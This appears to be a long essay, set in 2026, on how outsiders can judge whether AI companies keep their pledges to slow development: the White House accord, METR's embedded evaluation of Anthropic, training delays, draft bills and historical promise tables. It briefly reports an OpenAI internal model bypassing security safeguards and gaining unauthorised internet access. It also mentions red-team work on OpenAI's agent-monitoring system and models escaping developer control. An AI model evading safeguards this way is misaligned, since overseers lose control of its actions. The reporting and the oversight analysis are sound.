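On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that they agreed to four layers of controls and audits for their most advanced models, and that Congress could later turn the terms into law. The controls include internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The accord is not legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

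The signatories face no penalty for breaking the accord and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan, whose model of three racing labs appeared earlier, concludes that the accord would not slow the signatories. Auditing a lab's safety procedures does not change the lab's odds of commercial leadership, so it still gains as much from speed. The audits could still lower the risk if they led labs to put more effort into safety.

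Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from the accord's lack of a speed limit, but it doesn't rule out that the accord could help prepare for a later one. Real companies, unlike the labs in Gan's model, can react to each other. If they later agreed to limit their speed, they might use auditors to check whether rivals were complying, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this would make the agreement easier to sustain.

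By the end of September, the leaders and employees had made these statements:

| Statement | Who made it | Type | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should advance more slowly | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Endorsement | Nothing specific |
| The US government should support tools for pacing | 1,171 employees | Request for action | Whether the government acts |
| Companies and governments should agree on limits to the rate of progress | Amodei | Request for rules | Whether they agree |
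| Outside evaluators will get employee-like access | Amodei for Anthropic, Altman for OpenAI | Commitment | Who they are and what they can see |
| OpenAI will not sell shares to the public in 2026 | Altman | Commitment | Whether it does |
| Companies will adopt safety controls and allow audits | The accord's six signatories | Commitment | Whether outside auditors start work |

Every commitment in the table concerns oversight or finance. A company could keep all of them while developing AI as fast as it could.

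### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic acted quickly on its own commitment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, the company said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR and was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to remove sensitive findings from what they published.

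METR staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's promise was therefore easier to make, because it continued and extended an existing arrangement. The promise was still a real concession, because the evaluators went on to publish conclusions that embarrassed the company.

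There is less public evidence of such access at OpenAI. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, as it stood on or before 21 July. They found several. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but that METR had not verified the fixes. The access was unusually deep, but the test lasted only three weeks, whereas in September Altman endorsed a continuing presence.

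### METR's finding about Anthropic

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those a computer can grade. The Associated Press reported the result under the headline *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), which could lead readers to conclude that Anthropic had broken its word.

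METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. From October 2025 the index grew 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its models' earlier scores, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or it may tune its models to tests less than other companies do. METR called its estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

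METR was confident that the growth in computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

This is not evidence of a broken pledge, because METR's staff left on 29 October, less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, and the trend they measured covered a year. If Anthropic had been going at twice its old speed and returned to its old speed on 12 September, its average for the year would have been about 1.9 times the old speed instead of 2.0, a difference METR's data could not detect. The models METR examined also reflected decisions that managers had made months earlier.

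Amodei had not promised to return to the old speed either. If AI assistance would have tripled a company's rate of progress and the company only let it double, it would have slowed down by a third while still going twice as fast as the year before. This is a fair reading of his statement that progress would still seem fast. On this reading, nearly any speed is compatible with the pledge unless the company says in advance how fast it would otherwise have gone.

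### What Anthropic had told the public

METR's other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), compares what Anthropic published in August with a private version. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private measures.

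The public sentence may have been true, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close Anthropic was to the limit. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. It agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

That threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In early November, as it prepared to sell shares, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), but Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline, since the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed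 much, and METR used an average over 19 months.

Crossing the threshold would not by itself force Anthropic to stop, because since February its promises to delay have also depended on its competitors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter themselves. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This is consistent with wanting the industry to slow down, but a company protecting trade secrets would redact the same things.

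Gan's model provides an unexpected argument against the secrecy. If every lab published its findings about capabilities at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan acknowledges that occasional disclosures by one company would not have this effect and that foreign rivals could read them.

METR's independence has limits. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and one member of the team declined a job offer from the company during talks. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its conclusions are more credible because it published the criticism anyway.

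### What a slowdown would look like

A reader who wanted to know whether a company had slowed down could look for several changes:

| Evidence | Sign of a slowdown | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Slower improvement in models that began training after September | Such models take months to appear |
| Computing power | A smaller share for making models more capable | Companies keep the figures secret |
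| Training schedule | Runs that start later than earlier plans said | Outsiders need to see the earlier plans |
| Use of AI in research | A gap between finishing a model and using it to build the next | Only insiders can see when use begins |

The division of computing power between capabilities and safety would be the most useful measure, because a company can change it within days and an evaluator can read it from internal records. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as confidentiality or lack of time. But the check would have shown outsiders more about its priorities than any test score, and Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion by letting METR finish it.

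New model releases are much weaker evidence of whether companies are keeping their pledges. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models were available by the middle of the month. But no company had promised to stop releasing models, and developers plan and train them well before release.

Test scores from that period have the same limitation. METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months for largely software tasks. The trend shows no slowdown, but it would not yet show one that began in September. If scores are still rising as quickly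 in the spring of 2027, that will be much better evidence that the pledges changed little.

### Two delays and a two-week wait

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the company would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports both decisions.

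OpenAI's delay shows that it would interrupt training after a security failure. Many companies would do that for purely practical reasons, since a model that escapes its restrictions can damage its maker. Amodei stressed that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted Anthropic's decision. If that is true, Anthropic's decision is better evidence of a willingness to slow down for safety. Anthropic also announced it while seeking investors, who might have preferred to hear that the next model was coming.

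How much Anthropic gave up depends on its original start date, which Lotz does not report. The company lost at least two months if it had meant to start in October, but may have lost only two weeks, partly over the holidays, if it had planned on mid-December. Large training runs are also delayed for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or faulty data, and a company could describe that as caution. METR's team could check this by comparing the new date with internal plans from before September.

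A late start also sets a lab back by less than the length of the delay. In Gan's model, a lab's computing power doubles every six months even while its research is paused, so it has more when it resumes. By Gan's equations, a lab that stopped all capability research for the first two months of an 18-month takeoff would finish only about three weeks late. A two-month stop after month 15 would delay it by about seven weeks. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to only 22. Anthropic's delay was milder than a complete stop, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait to start pre-training.

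These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. They could still be useful, since safety research can continue during them.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

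The rule is aimed at the right target if METR is correct that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Cotra uses a simple model to make rough estimates of how large that effect may be. If the pace of overall progress has doubled while training compute has grown at its old rate, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done to improve methods that quickly. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about ten, because each further improvement is harder to find.

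However, two weeks is a short wait. Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model every 90 days and each one speeds up research by 20%. Researchers would use the older model for the first 14 days of each cycle, which would add a little over two days to their work. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would add seven days. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier. The rule may be most useful as practice, since a company that already has procedures for a 14-day wait could extend it to 60 days if its rivals agreed to do the same.

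### Proposals, and the critics' replies

The delays came with new requests for rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He named no evidence that would lead the company to that view, so this is only a stated intention.

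Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposals the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits" on how far AI's intelligence exceeds people's, and proof that safeguards were sufficient before developers pass each new level of capability. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposals as a request for AI labs to agree on limits.

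Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). This is too harsh on the demand for safeguards, which could hold a company back if someone else set the levels and judged the proof. It is fairer to the idea of evolving limits, because a limit that rises whenever a more capable model is ready would never stop any model. Anthropic's experience since 2023 shows how readily a company revises thresholds that it sets for itself.

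Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for a leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's whole strategy, replying that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers the leading developers' safety standards far too low for this to be a good trade.

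Amodei replies that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and that the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice. METR's findings strengthen his objection in one respect, because if Anthropic's progress has doubled, its effect on the speed of the race has probably grown too, and waiting two weeks per model does little to offset that.

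### The argument from China

Sacks and other critics of the September pledges argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was reconsidering in a similar way. Amodei partly agreed with the critics, writing that democracies could slow down only as much as their companies' lead allowed, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead and threaten national security.

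This limit is hard to reconcile with Amodei's hopes for the extra time. If American companies were six months ahead, for example, they could not slow down by a year without falling behind. He would need either an agreement with China or a longer lead, which is one reason he also supports restricting exports of advanced chips. He thought the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by joint testing of models before release, and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. In his November essay, he welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

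*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between two leading AI powers and makes the argument about China more precise. In one scenario, the leading country restrains its own companies while the other keeps racing. Two of the rules it examines, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before using new models for research, make the leader's AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world as a whole. Both rules slow the leader mainly toward the end, when AI is most capable and the other country can catch up.

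Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles a small-scale version of the second of those rules. It is too short to let a Chinese developer catch up, but the result is a reason not to simply lengthen it in one country. The result is also based on the assumption that the follower keeps racing whatever the leader does. But a follower that learns much from the leader's models would slow down when the leader did, and a government that saw its rival's restraint might be more willing to negotiate.

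An agreement to pause AI development would need strong verification, because computing power keeps growing during a pause. A country that began cheating late in the pause could therefore catch up with the most advanced models faster than one that began at the start, even if both were equally far behind. The longer the pause lasted, the faster inspectors would have to detect violations.

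## Which signs separated kept promises from broken ones

A sign helps an outsider predict whether a company will keep a promise only if it is more common among companies that keep such promises than among those that break them. Suppose 200 companies make the same pledge and 100 will keep it. Without other evidence, an outsider should give each company a 50% chance of keeping it. Suppose also that 90% of keepers and 80% of breakers publicly repeat the pledge, and that 60% of keepers and 10% of breakers take a costly step that someone outside the company has verified.

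| What the company has done | Keepers | Breakers | Chance that it keeps the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Made the statement | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Made the statement and taken the step | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Made the statement but not taken the step | 36 | 72 | 33% |

The statement hardly changes the forecast because nearly everyone makes it. The costly step changes it a great deal, and so does its absence.

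These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the two signs are independent within each group. Keepers must be equally likely to take the step whether or not they make the statement, and the same must hold for breakers. Real signs often overlap. If a company hires an auditor and is then praised for it in a scorecard, counting the praise as another costly step would raise the forecast from 87% to 98%, although the outsider has learned nothing new.

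### The cases side by side

| Promise | Price of keeping it | Who could check | Penalty for breaking it | Escape clause | Position in the race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause some gene splicing (1974) | Seven months' delay for everyone | Other biologists, after publication | Lost reputation | None, but the pause was temporary | Leaders and rivals all waited | Kept, as far as anyone knows |
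| Follow the NIH's rules at UCSF (1977) | Possibly losing the insulin gene | The NIH and the university, months late | Loss of grants, never imposed | None | Close to its rivals | Broken |
| Boeing: keep the FAA informed about the MAX | Possible simulator training and lost sales | The FAA, relying on Boeing's staff | Criminal penalty | None | Answering Airbus | Broken |
| Responsible Care: cut pollution (1989) | Cleaner plants | Anyone, from emissions data | Expulsion, never used | No amount set | Many competing firms | Members did no better than others |
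| Seoul: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Small | Anyone | None | None for publication | Leaders and followers | Mostly kept, some late or missing |
| OpenAI: nonprofit control (2019) | Harder fundraising | Two attorneys general | Legal action | None | Near the front | Kept on paper, after outside pressure |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for safety (2023) | Chips that products needed | Insiders | None | No schedule | Near the front | Probably broken |
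| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag (2023) | Possibly its place among the leaders | Mainly Anthropic | None | Emergencies, then rivals' conduct | Near the front | Withdrawn before any pause |
| Google: no AI weapons (2018) | Military contracts | Staff, and outsiders if a contract became known | Staff protests | None for weapons | Near the front | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Anthropic: two limits on military use | A contract, then possibly billions of dollars | The Pentagon | Lost reputation | Exceptions on request, according to a Pentagon official | Near the front | Kept so far |
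| Anthropic: admit outside evaluators (2026) | Embarrassing findings | The evaluators | Lost reputation | Power to redact | Near the front | Kept so far, with many redactions |

This comparison leaves out the atomic bomb because the physicists who feared Germany never promised to stop when the German threat ended. It also leaves out the 2026 calls for a slower pace, since no company specified what that pace should be.

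The most useful sign in the table is whether keeping the promise would let a rival overtake. That was a risk in the cases of the UCSF researchers, Boeing, OpenAI's safety team and Anthropic's pause, but not for the biologists in 1974, whose rivals waited too. The amount of money at stake was a worse guide. Anthropic risked far more revenue over its military limits than OpenAI would have lost by giving its safety team more chips. Anthropic may also have recovered some of its loss, since its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal, according to Axios.

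There are two exceptions. Google dropped its ban on weapons even though the ban did not threaten the company's place in AI. OpenAI wanted to end nonprofit control partly to raise money to compete, but kept it after two attorneys general questioned the plan.

The attorneys general had the relevant information before the decision was final, unlike the NIH and the FAA. The NIH could cut off grants and the FAA could ground aircraft, but the NIH learned of the breach months later and the FAA relied on Boeing's own employees. Information alone was not enough either. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions, but Responsible Care set no target and punished nobody.

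A change in a promise's wording gave some early warning. Anthropic added its exception for rivals' conduct 16 months before it withdrew the promise to pause. Outsiders can see such changes only if a company publishes each version, so relying on this sign could lead them to judge the most open company the least reliable.

Several other signs did little to separate kept promises from broken ones. Companies used strong language about both. Boeing and the UCSF researchers faced the most severe formal penalties and broke their rules anyway. Neither had an escape clause, so lacking one didn't ensure that a promise would be kept. Boeing was catching up with a rival, which fits the tentative experimental finding that people take more risks when they fall behind, but OpenAI was near the front when it fell short on its computing power promise. A company's record on one kind of promise was also a poor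 guide to its behavior on another, since Anthropic kept its military limits and dropped its pause commitment in the same week.

### Why the table proves less than it seems to

These cases were famous or well documented, so they are not a fair sample. Suppose companies make 100 promises and keep 80. If historians cover 10 of the 20 broken promises but only 4 of the 80 kept ones, 71% of the promises in their books will be broken ones. The table can't show how often companies keep their word. It also can't show which signs are more common among keepers, because that would require cases chosen without regard to those signs, and a company that makes a large sacrifice is more likely to attract attention.

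A feature could also match the results by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each of ten promises had a feature, there would be an 11% chance that the feature would match the results in at least eight cases or be wrong in at least eight. With five such features, as in the table, there is a 44% chance that at least one would look this informative. The overtaking rule deserves some extra confidence because the race models predicted it. The value of early information has less support, and both need testing on promises whose results are still unknown.

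### What companies ask legislators for

A company's lobbying can show which of its promises it would accept as legal requirements. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after legislators adopted some of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by joining European or federal arrangements instead.

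Supporting SB 53 committed Anthropic to little that was new, because it already published most of what the law requires. A company could sincerely prefer one national law, so opposing SB 1047 did not prove bad faith. Companies' positions also vary from bill to bill. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing Illinois bills on what should happen when AI causes a catastrophe (Munis, 2026). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that by September OpenAI was supporting the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require outside evaluators.

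Political donations are harder to dismiss than statements because they cost money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes Anthropic's gift to Public First, which opposes a better-funded group that planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. But $20 million was only about half a day's revenue for Anthropic at the time.

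The most revealing evidence was a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and had not meant to publish. Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

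To block a model under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have had to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports this objection and concludes that business interests had won out over safety. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research.

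By early December Congress had three stronger proposals to consider, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could block one | Stronger state safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom developers may pay | By persuading a federal court | Overridden in several areas |
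| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | By order of a new regulator | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval that every release would need | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

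*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said that legislators had wanted to see the company's published policy proposals as a bill, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz thought offering such weak terms as a starting point was itself a bad sign.

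The government had tried to cut Anthropic off from federal work earlier in the year, which gave the company a reason besides profit to want a court involved. But that doesn't explain why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, so the draft is reasonable evidence that in October Anthropic was asking for less outside control than its public essays implied.

The company's stated position has since changed. In his November essay, Amodei called for evaluators that are government agencies or licensed by them, and for the government to have the power to block both releases and internal use. He also wrote that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits, a passage Mowshowitz quotes approvingly. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in December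 he admitted that the leaked text should not have looked like a complete bill and that its section on state laws was too broad. He added that Anthropic would support what it had said it would support, and that this would soon be clear. Outsiders can check this by looking at which bills it endorses and what changes it requests.

A company can easily endorse regulation it doesn't want. It can praise a strict bill that has no chance of passing, or let a trade association oppose the bill on its behalf. Its lobbying would be much better evidence if it published every draft and amendment it sends to legislators.

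### Who leaves, and who can speak

Outsiders learn about departures when well-known researchers resign, and some explain why, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI. But a few resignations are weak evidence of broken promises, because a safety team of 200 with an ordinary turnover of 15% would lose 30 people a year even if the company kept all its promises. Safety staff leaving much faster than other researchers at the same company would be stronger evidence.

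People may also leave because their own views have changed. In October 2026, Transformer, which Hashim writes for, published advice from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that people who prioritise safety should leave frontier AI companies. If many follow it, departures will rise even at companies whose conduct hasn't changed.

A lack of internal safety reports can also mislead, because employees may stay quiet out of fear even where the law protects them. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested shares of former employees who broke a promise not to criticise it. The company dropped the provision after journalists revealed it. SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious dangers, and Cimino said Anthropic's draft would have left whistleblower laws to the states.

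Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think it will help them get the job.

A company could make its departures look better by paying unhappy researchers as advisers, or it could open a reporting hotline that managers ignore. An anonymous staff survey that an outsider runs every year, with the same questions and published results, would be harder to manipulate.

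### The share of resources that goes to safety

OpenAI's 2023 pledge is still unusual because it included a percentage. Companies more often describe their effort in general terms. In his September essay, for example, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts, which could mean 10% or 40%, to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them.

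Even an exact figure depends on what a company counts as safety work. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, including 100 on its safety team and another 100 who train models to follow instructions. The second group makes the product more useful and may also make it safer. The company could move that group to the safety team and double its published share of safety researchers from 10% to 20% without changing anyone's work.

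A share can also fall while safety work grows. If a company devotes 10% of 100 units of computing power to safety one year and 5% of 500 units later, its safety work grows from 10 units to 25. The larger amount may allow better research, but the company's capabilities work has grown from 90 units to 475. Outsiders need both the amount and the share, and a definition of safety work that stays the same from year to year. An embedded evaluator could check all of these without publishing trade secrets.

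### How long testers get

Release dates are public, and safety reports sometimes state how long outside testers had with a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days, while some had previously had months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both could be true, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But some dangers take time to find, especially when testers have to learn how to get around a model's safeguards.

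A long testing period can be just as misleading. A company may give outsiders 30 days with an early version and then change the model in the final week. It may also have been using the model internally for months. A company can improve its record without testing any better by handing over an unfinished version sooner.

Testing at fixed intervals has a different weakness, which is that an assessment can be badly out of date before the next one begins. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies over the bill, which would require independent evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk every four months. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of the software tasks that models can complete more than doubles in that time.

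The most useful figure would be the number of days between testers receiving the final version and its first use for real work, inside or outside the company. It would also help to know whether a test result had ever delayed a release. If none has, either the models have all been safe enough or the tests can't stop a release.

### Signs about the whole industry

Some evidence about a company's sincerity is almost useless for judging the danger to everyone else. For example, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will delay its next training run by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

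Yet the delay may barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates a median effect of only two or three days. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is small because research continues while the training run is on hold. The delay could still be a costly signal, because a late product can lose customers.

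The same model shows larger effects from a waiting period before each new AI model can help with research on its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law that starts with 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
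| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and the 60-to-90-day estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. The mathematician Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In Häggström's example, AI reaches a critical level of capability after six more generations of models, so the waits would total at most 84 days.

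One developer's reliability also has a limited effect when any developer could cause a disaster. Suppose five developers each have an independent 80% chance of keeping an essential safeguard. The chance that all five keep it is 33%. If one becomes 99% reliable, that chance rises to 41%. A common rule that made all five 90% reliable would raise it from 33% to 59%.

A forecast for the whole industry therefore needs different evidence:

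| Sign | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of close rivals | One company's restraint usually achieves less when others can take its place | Companies too far behind to win put little pressure on the leaders |
| Size of the lead | A secure leader can afford to be careful | The leader may use its advantage to go faster |
| Common rules | Careful companies lose less to careless ones | The rules may not cover foreign rivals |
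| Outside verification | Rivals can confirm that others are holding back | Auditors may check only procedures |
| Reported near misses | Engineers can fix faults before a disaster | More reports may mean more danger or more honesty |

At the end of 2026 the first two signs were discouraging. None of the leading American companies was far ahead of the others. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so he favours an international agreement. There had been some progress towards common rules, but none of the three federal proposals had become law.

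Outside verification was developing faster. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Stan reports that they must have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty to fix the faults that testers find. Hiring auditors on time therefore deserves little credit, and stopping a release because of an auditor's findings would deserve much more.

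### A quiet record

People may also feel reassured because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. The space shuttle landed safely 24 times before *Challenger* broke apart. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38%.

A few years without an AI catastrophe are weaker evidence still. Suppose the yearly risk is either 1% or 10%, and both seem equally likely at first. After three years without a disaster, the chance that the true risk is 10% falls only from 50% to 43%. Even that small drop assumes the risk stays constant, but earlier models were much less capable than the ones companies are building now. And if a disaster would kill everyone, anyone who looks back will see no past disaster, however great the risk was.

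Near misses can reveal more. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, an incident in which two failed shows how much depended on the third. But people have to record near misses fully, and the captain of the Lion Air flight before the one that crashed did not.
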